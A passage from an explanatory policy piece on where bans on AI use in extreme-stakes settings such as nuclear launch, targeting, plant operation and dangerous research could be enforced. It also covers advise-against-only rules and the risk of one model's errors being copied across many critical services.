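| Launching nuclear weapons | Each nuclear state, over its own forces | Rivals can't check compliance |
| Choosing military targets | Defence ministries and legislatures | Hurried human approval can satisfy the rule |
| Running nuclear or chemical plants | The regulators that already license them | Staff may rely on AI advice informally |
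| Research into dangerous technologies | Funders, laboratories and their suppliers | Nobody knows in advance which discoveries are dangerous |
| Training and testing new AI models | Mostly the AI companies themselves | The company that sets the rule gains by relaxing it |

A ban is easiest to enforce at a nuclear power station, where a regulator can inspect the control room and withdraw the operator's licence. Such sites already have strong safety engineering, so they need a ban least. Enforcement is much weaker in war and research, the two settings that Shah and colleagues consider most dangerous. A ban on a specific project is more practical than a ban on AI in research generally. For example, funders can refuse to fund work on mirror bacteria, and suppliers can refuse to sell the components.

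Bans can also do harm if the AI system would be safer than the people it replaces. A well-tested program might have recognised the reflection in 1983 as sunlight, or warned the crew of the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was climbing like an airliner. A sensible rule might therefore let AI systems advise against an attack but not recommend one, so that their mistakes would tend to prevent attacks rather than cause them. But holding back can also be the wrong choice, and armed forces may not accept a system that can only slow them down.

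Banning AI from particular settings would not prevent replicated errors. A model that gives slightly wrong advice to one water company is not in an extreme-stakes setting, but it might be if it advised every water company in a country. To limit that risk, a regulator would have to count the critical services that depend on one model. Bank regulators already do something similar when they cap how much a bank may lend to a single borrower.
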